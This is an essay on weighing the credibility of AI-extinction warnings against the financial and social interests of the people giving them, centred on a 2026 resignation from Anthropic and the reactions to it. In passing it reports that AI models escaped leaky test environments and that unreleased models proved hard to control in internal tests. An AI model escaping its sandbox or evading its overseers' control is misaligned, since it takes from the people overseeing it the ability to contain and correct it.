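Suppose a roofer knocks on a homeowner's door and says the roof is about to collapse. If she points to a crack that he can see from the street, it doesn't matter that she wants the repair job, because the crack is the same whoever points it out. If she says a beam in the attic is rotten and he can't get in to look, he has only her word. Her interest in the job is then a good reason to get a second opinion, but not a reason to think the beam is sound.

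It is reasonable to doubt testimony because of who gives it, but rejecting an argument for that reason is the *ad hominem* fallacy. Courts, for example, let lawyers ask who is paying for a witness's time. The test for testimony is again the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely a signatory would be to give the warning if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose that a share b of people in the speaker's position would give the warning whatever the facts, because it benefits them. The rest warn only if they are convinced, which happens with probability h₁ if the danger is real and h₀ if it isn't. The ratio is then:

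[b + (1 − b)h₁] / [b + (1 − b)h₀]

Suppose h₁ is 60% and h₀ is 10%. If nobody would warn out of interest (b = 0), the ratio is 6. If a fifth of them would, it falls to about 2.4, and if half would, to about 1.5. The ratio never falls below 1, however large b is, so a warning from someone who profits by it may provide no evidence of risk, but it is not evidence of safety. Besides liars, b includes people whose sincere judgement is biased by an interest, a possibility that Goldman's example of drug research suggested.

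If someone speaks against their own interest, b is close to zero and the ratio returns to 6. It rises above 6 only if the sacrifice also deters people who are less sure. Sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can have poor judgement. If people like the speaker would be almost as worried in a safe world, the ratio stays close to 1 however sincere the speaker is.

### The charges against the industry

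The most popular suspicion is that talk of doom is advertising:

1. AI companies earn more when customers and investors think their technology is extremely powerful.
2. Anything that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful.
3. Talk of extinction therefore advertises AI.
4. People who profit from an advertisement would publish it whether or not it was true.
5. Their warnings are therefore poor evidence of danger.

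Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, suggests that extinction warnings help sell AI, because a system able to wipe out civilisation sounds able to handle work emails. The best evidence for this is that the warnings haven't hurt business. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

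However, that sentence was hardly a slogan, because companies have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus. The share price doesn't show that investors were paying for the danger either, since Anthropic also had enormous sales. Yann LeCun, who does not fear extinction by AI, calls such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. A company can look powerful without frightening anyone, for example by announcing a proof of a famous theorem.

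The fourth premise is the weakest. Serazio says only that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls them "criti-hype", a term for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it, but accepts that the Anthropic staff who gave them spoke in good faith. If they would have given the same warnings without any profit, the profit doesn't affect their credibility.

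A different suspicion is that companies want rules that keep out their rivals, which is one form of regulatory capture:

1. Complying with a rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.
2. Large companies can afford this and start-ups can't.
3. Fear of extinction makes governments more likely to write such rules.
4. Large companies therefore gain by spreading fear.

If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Altman's behaviour in May 2023 fits the charge of self-interest. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* reports that he asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models that month, and also threatened that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its AI Act, which would have made the company summarise the copyrighted data it trained on. But someone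 who sincerely feared extinction might also prefer a licence for dangerous models to a rule about copyright.

Only some AI rules favor large companies over smaller rivals. California's 2025 law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Lobbying for regulation can also backfire. Decker (2026), in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, argues that Anthropic's lobbying brought heavy-handed government restrictions. The company could have misjudged its interest or not been pursuing one, so the result is weak evidence about its motive. It is harder to assess whether a slowdown would serve the leading companies, because it would cost them money but might also preserve their lead.

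Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Leaders of some of the companies responsible for that harm signed the 2023 statement. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face told Vice that the statement drew public attention away from data consent, the legality of AI systems and the false information they produce. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded an AI education company, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that when regulators spend time on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, they have less time for rules about privacy, transparency and monopolies, which might cost technology companies more.

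This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but a warning can be distracting and still be true. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. By 2026 the two were also harder to separate, because people who feared extinction were citing AI break-ins that had already harmed companies.

The charges of capture and distraction also imply opposite effects on regulation. The *Nature* editorial that Price was answering said that talk of all-powerful AI "weakens arguments for regulating the industry", whereas under the capture charge the same talk strengthens them. Both charges could be right about different rules, but a critic who makes both should say which rules the companies want and which they hope to avoid. Otherwise, either more regulation or less would seem to confirm that the warnings were self-serving.

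None of the three charges applies well to academics, who made up much of the 2023 list and mostly had no models to sell. Professors can have other motives. Signing a statement about a distant danger is easy, and may make someone feel responsible without changing their own work. But if every executive and employee were removed from the list, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton would still be on it. Hinton had recently left Google to speak more freely, as Sullivan notes in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*. Removing the executives changes little because their names added little independent evidence.

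### Donors, friends and sceptics

People who don't sell AI can still have money at stake. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, estimates that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. A researcher with a grant from a donor who fears extinction has a reason not to conclude that the risk is negligible. Such donors probably also choose researchers who already agree with them. In that case, the grant didn't create the researcher's belief, but the number of worried researchers with grants would still mostly reflect the donors' views.

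Much of this money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and ranks AI among the most neglected dangers. LeCun says many people in AI safety are pushing its agenda. He points out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large charitable funder close to the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. A family connection may explain how an idea reached a company, but it doesn't show whether the idea is correct.

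Loyalty and reputation may influence people more than money does. In a group where nearly everyone expects disaster, someone who stops expecting it may lose friends as well as a job. Someone who has warned of extinction for twenty years would be embarrassed to take it back, as would someone who has spent years calling the warnings absurd.

Sceptics have financial and professional stakes too. LeCun now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was leading the effort to get the US military to adopt AI faster when he dismissed the latest warnings as a "doom loop" in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he had also helped lead negotiations with Anthropic that ended in lawsuits. The same formula applies to sceptics' reassurances as to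 warnings. If half of all AI investors would call AI safe whatever the facts, their reassurance is weak evidence that it is.

Rejecting a sceptic's argument on these grounds would be just as wrong. LeCun says that the models involved in recent break-ins did what people had asked and escaped because their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Other researchers can rerun those tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic did, and judging the results doesn't require knowing what shares LeCun owns.

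### Four warnings from insiders

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were gambling with people's lives, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of over 10%. Paul Christiano gave his Toronto lectures in November, and two weeks later Axios published the views of unnamed staff at both companies.

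The four sources had very different things to gain and lose:

| Source | Could gain | Could lose | Could know first-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Fame, and standing among people who share his fear | His job and his Anthropic shares | What colleagues at two companies say in private |
| Hubinger | Importance and money for his team | His employer's goodwill shortly before it sold shares | How far Anthropic has got in making AI safe |
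| Christiano | Attention for the research nonprofit he heads | Influence at OpenAI | What the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee sees |
| Unnamed staff | Higher share prices, if hidden models impress investors | Lower share prices, if the models frighten them, and their jobs if anyone identifies them | How unreleased models behave in tests |

Coxon's sacrifice answers the advertising charge fairly well. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares there. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a stake in the industry. He told Mills that he worried about what Anthropic would do under pressure but had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals. Someone who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left that out.

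Marcus, who thinks the prediction of extinction is absurd, gives the most useful answer to Coxon. He says Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies were thinking, but not to judge whether AI would wipe out humanity. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, soon supported Coxon's report about his colleagues. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that the more senior they are, the more concerned they are. Senior staff know more, which makes their concern more informative, but they usually own more shares as well.

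Ben Goertzel, who has spent years trying to build human-level AI, objects that Coxon feared AI long before he joined either company. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he describes the resignation as part of an organised network's media strategy, though he thinks Coxon's fear is sincere. If the fear came first, nothing Coxon saw at work created it, and his resignation is weaker evidence about the models, though it would still be good evidence that he meant what he said.

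Hubinger's estimate may be weaker testimony against interest than it looks. He gave it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, but Jacobin describes his statement as officially approved, and Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, so the estimate may have been less awkward for Anthropic than for another employer. His admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and was not clearly on track to have one, seems more telling. Producing that plan is his job, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) points out, so he is one of the few people who would know, and people rarely invent their own failures. His 10% estimate, by contrast, also depends on questions about politics and human resilience that nobody at Anthropic can settle from the inside.

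Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He proposed that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which would be expensive for OpenAI, and he admitted that few people agree with him. But he had a prior stake in AI safety, having written an influential paper on it with Amodei in 2016, as Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

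Christiano's place on the board's safety committee adds less weight to his estimate than it might seem to listeners who assume he had secret reasons for alarm. He said that he was not reporting the board's views, and the evidence that Constantin reports him citing included the two companies' recent mathematical results and a finding by METR, which other people can also examine.

The Axios report draws on the most private knowledge and is the hardest to judge. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources. They said that the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. The report appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and a rumour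 of astonishing hidden models is what we would expect if the warnings were advertising. But staff also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which the companies would not want to publicise.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that the models were hard to control. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The lack of a denial makes the report more credible, because each company had a strong reason to deny the problem if it honestly could.

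### Building what one fears

Jacobin asks why people who see a 10% chance of extinction keep building AI. A doctor who smokes while telling patients to stop is a hypocrite, but is still right that smoking causes cancer. Similarly, continuing to build AI weakens these people's warning only if it shows that they don't believe it.

Signatories who keep building AI may still believe it could cause extinction, because many researchers think someone worse would build it if they didn't. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-four chance of being first to superintelligence, and the risk of extinction is 10% if it wins and 20% if a careless rival does. With the careful company in the race, the total risk is 17.5%. If it quits, a careless rival is certain to win and the risk rises to 20%. The company's staff can sincerely believe that the race they are part of has a 17.5% chance of killing everyone,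 and that quitting would raise that chance.

However, a small change in assumptions can reverse this result. If the careful company's presence makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total risk with the company in the race is 20.5%, and it should have quit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic responds that it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

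Believing that rivals are worse is also convenient for anyone with a well-paid job and valuable shares. Marks listed both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors among the reasons companies keep building, and Coxon said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps to justify pushing ahead. We should therefore be more suspicious of what insiders say about their rivals than of what they say about the danger. Insiders who want to keep building AI with a clear conscience have a motive to think the danger is small, so a high estimate from them goes against at least one of their interests.

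Signatories' behaviour can help show whether they are insincere or really fear their rivals. Someone who builds AI only because others would should want a rule that stops everybody at once. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. This is consistent with sincerity, but they risk little by calling for a law while the president is denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and seems unlikely to sign one. Support for a specific, enforceable limit would be better evidence.

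Promises are also weak evidence of what someone believes, because making one requires no sacrifice. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that exchange. Coxon's case is stronger evidence because Coxon had a real choice and gave up the shares.

### Price's rule for attacks on messengers

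Price observes that experts on risk often have to deliver unwelcome news, and that people whose plans would suffer have a reason to attack those experts. Decision-makers will therefore hear a lot about the character and motives of whistleblowers. Price argues that good procedures should filter out such information "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice".

Some of the attacks on Coxon are easy to dismiss. According to Marcus, people spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. But his actual length of service is relevant to his credibility. Someone who spent four months at Anthropic knows less about the company than someone who spent five years there, and would be a weak witness to how it had changed.

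The rule is harder to apply to claims like David Sacks's. The investor suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). If Coxon and the colleagues who backed him had planned their posts together, their agreement would count for less because they would not be independent witnesses, but it would not follow that any of them was lying. The suggestion needs evidence before anyone gives it weight.

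Price complains that *Nature* impugned the motives of the scientists who raised concerns, but his own rule allows some of what the editorial said. The remark that fear of AI encourages investment is relevant to Altman's credibility but almost irrelevant to that of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom Price cites. Readers therefore have to apply the rule to each signatory separately.

Readers also have to apply the rule themselves. Price says hospital managers should not be able to overrule consultants on critical care, but no institution yet has that kind of authority over warnings about AI, and many officials who might judge those warnings have stakes of their own. Readers can't apply the rule at all to the unnamed staff who spoke to Axios, because they can't tell who owns shares, who has a grudge and who has tested the models. They must rely on the reporter to have asked.
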